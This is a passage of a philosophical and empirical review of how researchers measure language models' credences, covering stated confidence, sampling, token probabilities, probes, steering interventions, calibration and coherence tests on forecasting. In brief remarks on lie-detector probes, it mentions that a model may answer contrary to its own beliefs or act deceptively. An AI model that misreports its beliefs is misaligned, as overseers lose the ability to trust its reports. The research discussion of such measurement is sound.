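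Dragonevskiy calls this a mismatch between imitating a text and answering questions about the world. Real training text has more than two authors, and they don't contradict each other so neatly, so the theorem shows a possible cause but not that it is the actual one. One way to test this is to check whether the answers vary with features of style that correlate with opinion in the training text, as they should if this is the cause. Such variation could mean that the model has a different credence in each style, or that it has no credence of its own and is estimating what various authors would say.

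Some apparent incoherence comes from treating the probability of a string of words as a credence. Suppose that after some prompt, a model assigns "It will rain" a probability of 0.0003 and "It will not rain" a probability of 0.0001. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to less than 1 whenever other strings have any probability, and they treat this as a source of logical errors in models' output. The shortfall is poor evidence about the model's credences, since it would arise even if those credences were coherent.

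Dividing both numbers by their total gives 0.75 and 0.25. These add up to 1 because the researcher normalized them, and any two positive numbers would do the same after this division. Coherence is evidence about the model only when the method of measurement could have produced incoherent results.

Bad reporting is easier to establish if researchers can find a state inside the network that works as its confidence. If the model is reporting badly, that state should give coherent values for rain and no rain even when the written answers conflict. Researchers could also check whether changing the state changes what the model writes. If the internal values conflict in the same way as the answers, incoherent credences become the better explanation. Coherence alone would not show that the state is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other structures can be coherent, such as one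 that tracks whether most Westerners believe a sentence. They therefore also require a belief-like state to be accurate on suitable questions, to work the same way across subjects, and to help determine the output.

The hypothesis that the model has no credence gains support if researchers find no such state and the written numbers don't behave as credences should. For instance, the numbers wouldn't change with new evidence about the weather, and the model would ignore them when deciding whether to take an umbrella. Incoherence alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since people have incoherent beliefs too. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree, and think that talk of belief becomes less useful as coherence declines. They don't say where it stops being useful, so a guaranteed profit of 10p in the pound has no fixed interpretation. To decide whether a model with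 that score is incoherent or merely reports its confidence badly, researchers need to measure its confidence without relying on the number it writes.

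## How are credences measured in a language model?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how confident a language model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. She can ask it for a percentage, ask it a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers, compare the probabilities it gives to the tokens "true" and "false", or train a probe on its internal activity. Each method would give her a number between 0 and 1 even if the model had no credence about the film, so she also needs a reason to think that the number depends on the model's credence. Keeling and Street looked for such a reason for the first three methods and found no adequate one. They concluded that scientists' claims about models' credences might be generally false even if models have credences.

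### Asking for a percentage

In a fresh session, a researcher asks "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and the model writes "75%". Taken at face value, this answer gives the model a credence of 0.75. The method assumes that the model has some state of confidence about who directed the film and that this state determines the number it writes.

Keeling and Street object that a lottery stands between any such state and the report. Suppose the network gives "75" a probability of 0.40, "90" a probability of 0.35 and "60" a probability of 0.25. Without any change in the network, the model may then report any of the three. Averaging deals with this noise. If $r_i$ is the report in session $i$, the average

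$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

settles at 76.5% as the number of sessions $n$ grows. Keeling and Street accept that a tight cluster of reports could be informative, as it would be for a person who is about 95% sure and says 93% one day and 96% the next.

Averaging doesn't explain why the reports cluster where they do. Developers train models to continue human text, and people who discuss films often write "I'm 95% sure". Keeling and Street don't count models' reports as evidence that credences exist, because this training alone might explain them. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) likewise doubted that a model consults any record of its beliefs when asked about them, since it only needs to produce an answer that is reasonable given its training.

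If a stable confidence lay behind the reports, it should survive a change of format. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, gave five models from the Qwen2.5 family 3,000 questions each, on general facts and mathematics. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. For an agent with credence $c$ in its answer, answering has an expected score of

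$$c - 2(1-c) = 3c - 2,$$

so an agent that wants points should answer whenever $c$ is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed on 26.8% of those same questions. Across all the questions, the rank correlation between the numbers and the labels was 0.13, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order. It was 0.25 between the labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between the numbers and that choice. Ghosh and colleagues had fixed 0.60 in advance as the lowest acceptable value.

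The largest of these models had only 7 billion parameters, and stronger models seem to do much better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a single underlying belief for each case from a large number of a model's responses, then checked how much of that belief's predictive power one stated probability could recover. The figure was over 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones. So a strong model's stated probability does summarise something that also shows up in its other responses. But the "belief" here is a variable that researchers fitted to the responses, so the result doesn't show whether it corresponds to a state inside the network.

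### Counting the answers

The researcher can avoid asking about confidence altogether. She asks "Who directed *Fight Club*?" in $n$ fresh sessions, counts the $k$ answers that name Fincher, and takes

$$c = \frac{k}{n}.$$

In Keeling and Street's example, 95 answers of "David Fincher" out of 100 would indicate a credence of about 0.95 in that answer. If 40 answers named Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the estimated credence in Fincher would be 0.40. Researchers have to group answers by meaning before counting them, because "Fincher" and "David Fincher" are the same answer.

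Here too, repetition reduces noise. If the model's long-run rate of naming Fincher is 0.40, estimates from 100 sessions are typically off by about 0.05, and estimates from 10 sessions by about 0.15. But the long-run rate depends on settings that the researcher chose, including the temperature and the sampling rule, which determines which tokens can be sampled. Under a top-k rule, only the $k$ most probable tokens can be sampled (this $k$ is unrelated to the count above). Under a top-p rule, the software adds tokens to the pool, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds $p$.

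Suppose each director's name is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 0.40 for Fincher and 0.35 and 0.25 for the other two. If the model samples from all three names, it names Fincher 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 46% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 1, sampling from only the two most probable names gives 53%, and a top-p rule with $p = 0.3$ gives 100%, because Fincher's probability exceeds 0.3 on its own. The network is the same in all four cases, so it would be strange to attribute four different credences to it.

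As a partial remedy, Keeling and Street suggest setting both the temperature and $p$ to 1, so that the answers follow the probabilities the network learned in training. This removes distortions the researcher introduced, but they say we still lack a positive reason to expect an answer's frequency to match a credence.

Such a reason is needed because the frequency of a person's answers can differ from her credences. Someone who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film, and thinks Coppola and Tarantino much less likely, will say "Fincher" every time if she wants to be right. Her answer then has a frequency of 1, while her credence is 0.7. The two would match only if she varied her answers in proportion to her credences, which is a poor way to answer questions. A language model might do this because it samples its words at random. But developers also train models to give good answers, which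 should raise the frequency of the most likely answer above any credence the model has in it.

### From tokens to propositions

The third method needs no lottery. The researcher gives the model the text "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or false?" and reads off the probabilities of the two tokens that interest her. A common estimate is

$$c = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}.$$

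One way to estimate a model's credence in a statement is to divide the probability it assigns to "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If "true" has a probability of 0.60 and "false" has 0.20, the estimate is 0.75. The temperature and the persona in the prompt still affect the result, but the harder problem is getting from token probabilities to a credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street call a rule that does this a bridge principle, and they reject every version they consider.

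Hofweber and colleagues defend a bridge principle, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. It starts from the question "Is it the case that $p$?", where $p$ is any claim. The simplest proposal would be to equate the model's credence in $p$ with the probability of "yes". Suppose that for *Fight Club* this is 0.54. Hofweber and colleagues think that 0.54 is too low, because the model could also assent with "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". Write $q$ for the question and $A$ for the set of all such replies. The probability of assent is then

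$$as(p) = \sum_{s \in A} P(s \mid q),$$

which might come to 0.60. This is still too low, since some of the remaining probability belongs to evasions such as "As an AI language model I cannot address issues of this nature". So they define the probability of dissent, $ds(p)$, in the same way from "no", "never" and similar replies, and compare the two:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

If a model assigns probability 0.60 to assent and 0.20 to dissent, its credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. One practical suggestion is to approximate this by counting only the answers "yes" and "no". The accuracy of the approximation will vary from model to model.

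The definition is meant to apply to any model without altering it or adding to the question, so it does not force the model to answer "yes" or "no". It also leaves out replies like "I am quite sure that he did". We may later want to test whether a model uses such phrases only when its credence is high, and the test would be partly circular if the phrases had already helped to fix the credence. Anyone who applies the full formula has to avoid counting the same probability twice, because the probability that a reply begins with "yes" already includes every reply that begins "yes, he did".

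Keeling and Street criticize the final division, which treats everything except assent and dissent as irrelevant, including "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which express real attitudes to the claim. If a model replies "I don't know" 96% of the time, "yes" 3% and "no" 1%, the formula gives it a credence of 0.75, the same as the model that says yes or no four times out of five. This result could be defended on the grounds that a person who says "I don't know" may still lean three to one when pressed. But then "probably" should also count, and nobody has a principled way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably".

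Another problem is that rewording the question can change the measured credence. Suppose the researcher now asks "Is it the case that *Fight Club* was directed by David Fincher?" and finds that assent has a probability of 0.72 and dissent 0.08. The formula gives 0.90. Both questions concern the same proposition, so the model has credences of both 0.75 and 0.90 in it. These numbers are invented, but Keeling and Street note that models do give different probabilities for questions that mean the same thing. Always starting with "Is it the case that" doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher still has to choose a sentence to put after those words.

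Hofweber and colleagues discuss a related mismatch, in which a model's credences in $p$ and not-$p$ may not add up to 1. They say this would count against the model's rationality but not against their definition. That is a fair reply for negation, because $p$ and not-$p$ are different propositions and an irrational agent could have badly matched credences in them. But it doesn't apply when two wordings of the same proposition get different values. A function from propositions to numbers can't give one proposition two values, so in this case the definition fails to say what the model's credence is.

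The researcher could average over many wordings, but she would have to decide which to include and how to weight them. Keeling and Street point out that she would also need a new argument that the average tracks a credence. She could instead report a range from 0.75 to 0.90. Or she could say that the model has credences in sentences, which are easier to measure but are not what decision theorists mean by "credence".

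Even where the wording makes no difference, the probability of "yes" may reflect the training text more than any opinion of the model's. Hofweber and colleagues report early results from models that they and others trained from scratch on partly artificial text whose inconsistency they could control. The models' probabilities appeared to follow how inconsistent the text was. But a system that merely estimated how often people affirm a claim would show the same pattern. The researchers also restrict their account to what they call revealed belief, because the account can't detect when a model answers contrary to what it believes.

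### Reading the network's activity

A probe might detect such a model, because it doesn't rely on what the model says. The researcher collects many statements whose truth she already knows and feeds them to the model one at a time. After the last word of each, she records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers $h$. She then trains a small separate model on these lists. In the simplest kind of probe, the output is

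$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $w$ gives a weight to each number in the list and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the output is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The researcher then feeds the model "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and reads the output. The probe never sees the sentence itself, only the activity it produces.

To treat a probe's output of 0.7 as a credence, a researcher has to assume that the probe has found the network's own representation of truth and that this representation comes in degrees. The probe's formula guarantees neither. If 70% of the training statements that produced similar activity were true, a well-trained probe will output 0.7, even if the network sorts every statement into two groups, true and false. In that case the 0.7 reflects the probe's uncertainty about the network.

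A probe's success doesn't show what kind of attitude it has detected. Keeling and Street note that a probe could predict whether a claim is true from the model's desires, if the model happened to want what is true. Chalmers adds that a network may represent a claim only to suppose it for the sake of argument.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether truth probes detect anything as general as truth. They built on work by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b, adding 10,000 statements about capital cities and probing three late layers. On subjects left out of training, the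 probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly. The probes did best on the statements about capitals, which overlapped a lot with the statements about cities.

Almost none of these statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore negated statements about science and about companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the share of statements that the probes classified correctly, with the range over the three layers.

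| Test statements | Science | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, other negations in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would score about 50%. In the last row, the probes had trained on the original version of every test statement and on negated statements from the other subject, yet they did little better than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated science statements, so negation changed the activity, but the probes could not reliably classify the negated statements from it. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned another feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences. LLaMA may still have had a representation of truth that these probes missed.

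Collin Burns and colleagues developed a probe that needs no labelled statements and instead looks for a feature that takes opposite values for a claim and its negation. In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein report that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

These failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, and they treat all four as matters of degree.

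Accuracy requires that what we read from a model's internal state is mostly right on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it too. A scoring rule such as Brier's would measure the accuracy of credences. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. Researchers can apply this standard only to settled facts, since they can't score a probe on whether humans have free will. But on settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe may detect one of those instead.

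Coherence covers both negation and rewording. The state should give the same reading for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "*Fight Club* was directed by Fincher". The method should also work for combinations of claims. If it gives readings for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "Paris is in France", it should give one for the two joined by "and".

Uniformity requires a single way of decoding the model's internal state to work across subjects, from films to arithmetic. Without it, a researcher who checked her probe on questions she can already answer would have no reason to trust it on the rest. There is some evidence against uniformity. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a network's activity that separates true statements from false ones can differ between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly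 a practical requirement, because a model that stored its judgments in many different ways might still track the truth, but we would struggle to read them.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper in the rain. If researchers alter the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe classifies it as false, the advice should switch to the newspaper. In a simpler test of this kind, Marks and Tegmark altered activity along their candidate direction for truth and checked whether the model labelled statements differently as true or false. Use is hard to test for beliefs in general, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both rely on true beliefs but write different things.

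Attributing a credence requires a stricter version of this last standard, under which the *degree* of the state must affect the model's behaviour. For example, moving the state from 0.7 to 0.9 should make the model a little more willing to name Fincher without checking, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.9 should have a larger effect.

Probes have nevertheless become a common way to assign probabilities to a model's beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them because prompted judgements vary with wording and context. Its probes allow a third verdict, "neither", so that a missing opinion isn't necessarily recorded as a credence of one half. Hofweber and colleagues claim that a belief with a higher credence should be harder to give up in the face of new evidence. In the paper's results, a belief's probability predicted a meaningful part of its stability,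 but not all of it.

### What happens when researchers change the state

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses probes to look in models' activity for the beliefs that an ideal reasoner would hold before and after new evidence. The paper acknowledges that the probes couldn't show whether those beliefs influence the models' predictions, and then intervenes on the beliefs directly.

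*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed intervention on confidence. The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each and recorded the token probability of each model's chosen answer. In a separate pass, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The token probability from the first round predicted which questions a model would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the alternatives tested, including the question's topic and how easily outside sources could answer it. Adding the verbal rating improved the prediction further, although the rating was worse than the token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

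To test for a cause, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They chose 25 questions that it had answered with high confidence and 25 that it had answered with low confidence, all of them correctly. Subtracting the average activity for the second group from the average for the first gave them a direction $v$. They then changed the activity $r$ in a given layer to

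$$\tilde r = r + \alpha v$$

on 500 other trials, with different values of $\alpha$. Pushing the activity towards high confidence made Gemma abstain less, and pushing it the other way made it abstain more.

This is better evidence of use than any correlation, but the way Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions weakens it. They wanted the confidence that is active while the model decides whether to abstain, so they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Their direction therefore separates questions on which Gemma was close to abstaining from those on which it wasn't. Adding it could reduce abstention by directly lowering the probability of that option, without affecting any estimate of whether the answer is right. They also found that a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers accounted for most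 of the effect, but they measured that confidence by the probabilities of the same five options. A direction taken from the first round, where abstaining wasn't possible, would make a cleaner test.

Other interventions target the number the model writes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal activity when they stated high confidence with their activity when they stated low confidence. Shifting the activity along this difference raised or lowered the stated confidence roughly in proportion to the size of the shift, on both mathematics and trivia. The models stated their confidence without solving the problems at the same time, so the shift might affect only the stated confidence.

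There is some reason to think that the report and the model's accuracy depend on different features. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a result by Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction a probe uses to predict whether an answer is right is nearly at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence. If $w$ is the probe's direction and $v$ the other, then $w \cdot v$ is close to zero and

$$w \cdot (r + \alpha v) \approx w \cdot r.$$

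So a researcher could raise the model's stated confidence from 60% to 90% and leave the probe's reading almost unchanged. This would be unexpected if a single credence both guided the report and tracked accuracy.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) corrupted the tokens of Gemma's answer, which disrupted the model's ability to assess that answer, and then restored the original activity at a single position in the text. Restoring one position brought back part of the original stated confidence, and restoring another brought back nearly all of it. The stated confidence therefore draws on something the network works out about its own answer, rather than being a stock phrase that the question triggers. The network could be estimating the probability that the answer is right, or how confident a typical speaker would sound when giving it.

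### Do the methods agree?

If stated percentages, repeated answers and probes all measured the same credence, they should at least rank questions similarly. Ghosh and colleagues compared the three on the same questions. They sampled 10 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.8 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They trained the probes on the model's activity just before it began to answer. The models' unadjusted stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the other two measures (rank correlation 0.09). The probes and the sampled answers agreed moderately well in most cases.

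That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probes to predict whether the sampled answers would differ, not to predict the truth. They also built a classifier that saw only which words a question contained. The probes passed their checks in 24 combinations of model and question set. In 12 of these, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions, the probe did no better than this classifier at the layer where the probe first became informative. Questions about obscure people may use recognisable words, which a probe could pick up even if the network had not assessed what it knows. The probes often did better in later layers, so this doubt applies mainly to their early success.

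### Why good calibration is not enough

When the methods disagree, researchers often prefer the one with the best calibration. They usually sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall into bin $b$, $c_b$ is their average confidence and $a_b$ is the share that are right. This is the expected calibration error, and for perfect calibration it is zero.

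No measure of credence has consistently been the best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that favour stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement among samples. It also shows that which measure looks better can depend on the details of the comparison, even when the answers are the same.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Ghosh and colleagues had 842 test questions with a usable value for all three measures, and the models answered about 28% of them correctly. A forecaster who gave every answer a 28% chance of being right would have no calibration error but couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The ability to tell them apart is called resolution, and higher is better. The Brier score, averaged here over the questions, combines calibration and resolution, and lower is better.

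| Measure | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models stated their confidence here by giving one of the five labels. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. Ghosh and colleagues adjusted it to fit the models' success rate, after which it mostly stayed near that rate and never rose above 0.50 in 9 of the 10 combinations of model and question set. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution of stated confidence.

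A measure with excellent calibration and resolution could still fail to measure a credence, because calibration compares a number with the world, and a measurement of credence has to match a state of the model. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, among others, warned that a model might only be imitating a calibrated person. Suppose the training text contains thousands of reports by a good weather forecaster, who writes "80% chance of rain" whenever the barometer falls in a certain way. A model could learn to write "80%" whenever a text describes that kind of fall, and it would rain 80% of those times. Yet the model might have no state that functions as confidence in rain, and the 80% might play no part in its advice about whether to take an umbrella.

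Researchers can also produce the calibration themselves. Kumaran and colleagues chose the temperature that made the models' token probabilities fit the models' success rate on a separate set of 1,000 questions. This is a sensible way to get useful numbers, and it preserves the order of a model's confidence in its answers. But on Keeling and Street's view, the temperature that reveals the credence is the training value of 1, however badly the resulting probabilities fit the facts.

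Bad calibration also doesn't show that a measurement has failed. If a woman is completely certain of ten claims about films and three of them are false, an accurate measurement of her credences would still return 100% for all ten. Reporting 70% for each claim would be perfectly calibrated but would misstate her credences.

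## How coherent are the probabilities that models state?

Researchers test the coherence of a model's stated probabilities by asking about several related events and checking whether the answers obey the rules of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models of that time often failed this test, and that their errors were systematic and resembled people's. Newer experiments also measure the size of the errors and what affects it.

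### Fourteen questions about a share

In September 2026 Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on share prices. They chose 100 stock-days (one share on one date between August and December 2025) and showed each model the share's returns over the previous 60 trading days without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. The model stated a probability for each event in a separate session, to four decimal places.

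For each set of 14 answers, Andrews and Sarkar computed the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. In one unusually bad set, the two halves of a range had probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but the whole range had 0.8167, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 1.1%.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a model with public weights, was the most coherent of the 15, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002067. This profit is also the largest gap between the model's answers and the nearest coherent forecast, so its answers were within about 0.2 percentage points of coherence on average. The profit was at least 0.1% on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1% on six. Rounding to four decimals can't explain this, since it produces a profit of at most 0.005%. Chance can't explain much of it either, because the model nearly always repeated its answers exactly.

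At the other end of the range, Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.1994. That is about as incoherent as giving 0.7 to rain and 0.7 to no rain, or answering 0.5 to nearly everything. Answering 0.5 for all 14 events would score 0.25, because the probabilities of the four single ranges would add up to 2 instead of 1.

The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores, averaged over the events, ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Andrews and Sarkar could tell apart 101 of the 105 pairs of models by coherence but only 32 by accuracy. Skill makes little difference in forecasting share returns. If the four ranges had true probabilities of 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, even a forecaster who knew them would have an average Brier score of 0.203.

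More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is partly a result of the scoring, because incoherent probabilities get a worse Brier score than the nearest coherent ones whatever happens. If a bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.2 against a model, its incoherence worsens its average Brier score by at least 0.003, compared with a total spread of 0.019 between models. Some models' training data may also have included share prices from the period, which would inflate their accuracy but not their coherence.

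### When more answers have to fit together

Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B about two shares at once, including joint events such as both shares landing in their lowest range. Adding these joint events raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the whole original figure. But extra questions can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets of eight questions, each with four about single ranges of one share and four about joint events. In the linked sets, but not the dispersed ones, the four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-range probabilities. The linked sets were more incoherent by about 0.001, and by 0.002 when the events joined two days instead of two shares. The individual answers in the linked sets may have been no worse, because the extra equation exposes errors that would go undetected in a dispersed set.

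Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on an equation of this kind, the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

In one test item, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their track records whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared its direct answer for the overall probability with the value calculated from its other answers.

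He measured the gap in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When the probability is near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that depended on the wording from gaps that persisted across wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
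| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

(The persistent part is a root-mean-square over a subset of the items, so it can exceed the average gap.)

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within two percentage points of coherence on average. GLM and Gemini had equal average gaps but seem to have different problems. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed. This looks like instability, and averaging over wordings would remove much of it. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, which could mean that its credences are incoherent or that it consistently misreports them. Each model took only 83 tests, so the margins of error are wide.

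When Potash compared the three wordings of the same question, the wording that drew more reasoning from a model didn't produce more coherent answers. Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors. Those with a gap above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. A user who can't check a forecast could therefore treat incoherence as a warning sign.

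A small gap is weaker evidence, because a model that is certain of everything can pass many of these tests even when it is wrong. Potash therefore used only items whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9. Dragonevskiy found near-zero incoherence on most questions in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but nearly all the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Its median incoherence was 0.000 on capital cities, 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths, where 0.5 is the worst possible score.

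### Asking apart and asking together

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used forecasting questions about real events. They tested three rules on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, with ten scenarios for each rule. In separate chats, Gemini broke all three:

- It gave 3% to at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and 10% to a death toll in four figures.
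- It gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% to at least 75%, although controlling 75% includes controlling 70%.
- It gave 35% to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026, and 88% to there being none.

For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. This rate may overstate the models' incoherence. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation in a model's answers would count as a violation. Some of their reworded pairs also differ in meaning. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had earlier found violations by GPT-4o mini in 43% of negation tests and 27% of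 paraphrase tests.

When Filbry and colleagues put the related questions in one chat, with the earlier answers in view, Gemini's rate fell to 10% and Gemma's to one scenario in 30. GPT-OSS-120B likewise became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing events that weren't so closely related made the answers less coherent. The benefit therefore depends on seeing a closely related question, not just on answering more questions.

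Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across separate chats. The evidence is consistent with this, but a model that can see its first answer may simply choose a second that brings the total to 100%. A chat that asked first about the blockade of Taiwan might give 35% for a blockade and then 65% for no blockade, while a chat that asked in the reverse order might give 88% for no blockade and then 12% for a blockade. Both chats would pass the test, but their probabilities for a blockade would differ by 23 points. Anyone who attributes the credences to the weights also needs the opening answers from separate chats to be consistent with each other.

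### Coffee, phone batteries and hunches

A coherent forecaster can change its probabilities in response to almost any remark, as long as they stay consistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar tested whether GPT-OSS-120B does this by adding a short note from the person requesting the forecast to its prompts. In one note the requester mentioned having had coffee that morning, and in another that their phone battery was at 70%. Others expressed fear or optimism about the share. Most of the seven notes raised incoherence, in the worst cases about tenfold. The two largest effects came from the optimistic note and from one in which the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

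Anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen, would produce this pattern. Suppose a model would give 0.15 to a sharp fall and 0.85 to anything else. If the number 70% pulls each answer a fifth of the way towards itself, they become 0.26 and 0.82, which add up to 1.08. A phone battery gives the model no reason to change its answers like this. The hunch is a less clear case, because the requester attached it to every question. The requester told one session that a sharp fall was 70% likely and another that the absence of one was 70% likely, so the two sessions had different evidence.

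Andrews and Sarkar varied the prompt for one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers were more coherent when they told it how many of the past 60 share returns fell in each range, but much less coherent when they instructed it to count the returns itself and then apply its judgement. Adding the company's name raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. A coherence score therefore describes a model under a particular prompt. Andrews and Sarkar warn that the ranking of the 15 models might change under other prompts and that share returns may not represent other subjects.

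### Does a credence stay put without new evidence?

Coherence also constrains how a single credence changes over time. Someone who is 60% sure of rain on Friday, but fully expects to be 80% sure by tomorrow, should be 80% sure already. New evidence can still move the credence, but not in a direction the believer could have predicted. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

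Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for predictable changes in Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities. They had the model answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly in the same session and recorded the probability of each option before every answer. The model's earlier answers contain no new information about the question, so the average probabilities over many runs should stay level. Instead, they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift mostly disappeared when Kim and colleagues began the session with five answers that the model had given separately.

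Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures make it hard to accept their suggestion that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't access straight away. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once in the ordinary way. The settled probabilities were right only 50% of the time, or 78% if the session began with the five separate answers. If the settled state were the model's real opinion, that opinion would depend on how the session started and could be much less accurate than the model's first answer.

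A sequence can settle without uncovering anything. Put a red ball and a blue ball in an urn, draw one at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat. If $r$ of the $n$ balls are red, the expected share of red after the next draw is

$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{n+1} + \frac{n-r}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{n+1} = \frac{r}{n},$$

so the share is a perfect martingale. It always settles down, but it may do so anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the luck of the early draws. A model that tended to repeat its recent answers would behave in much the same way, and Kim and colleagues themselves describe the settling as a feedback loop.

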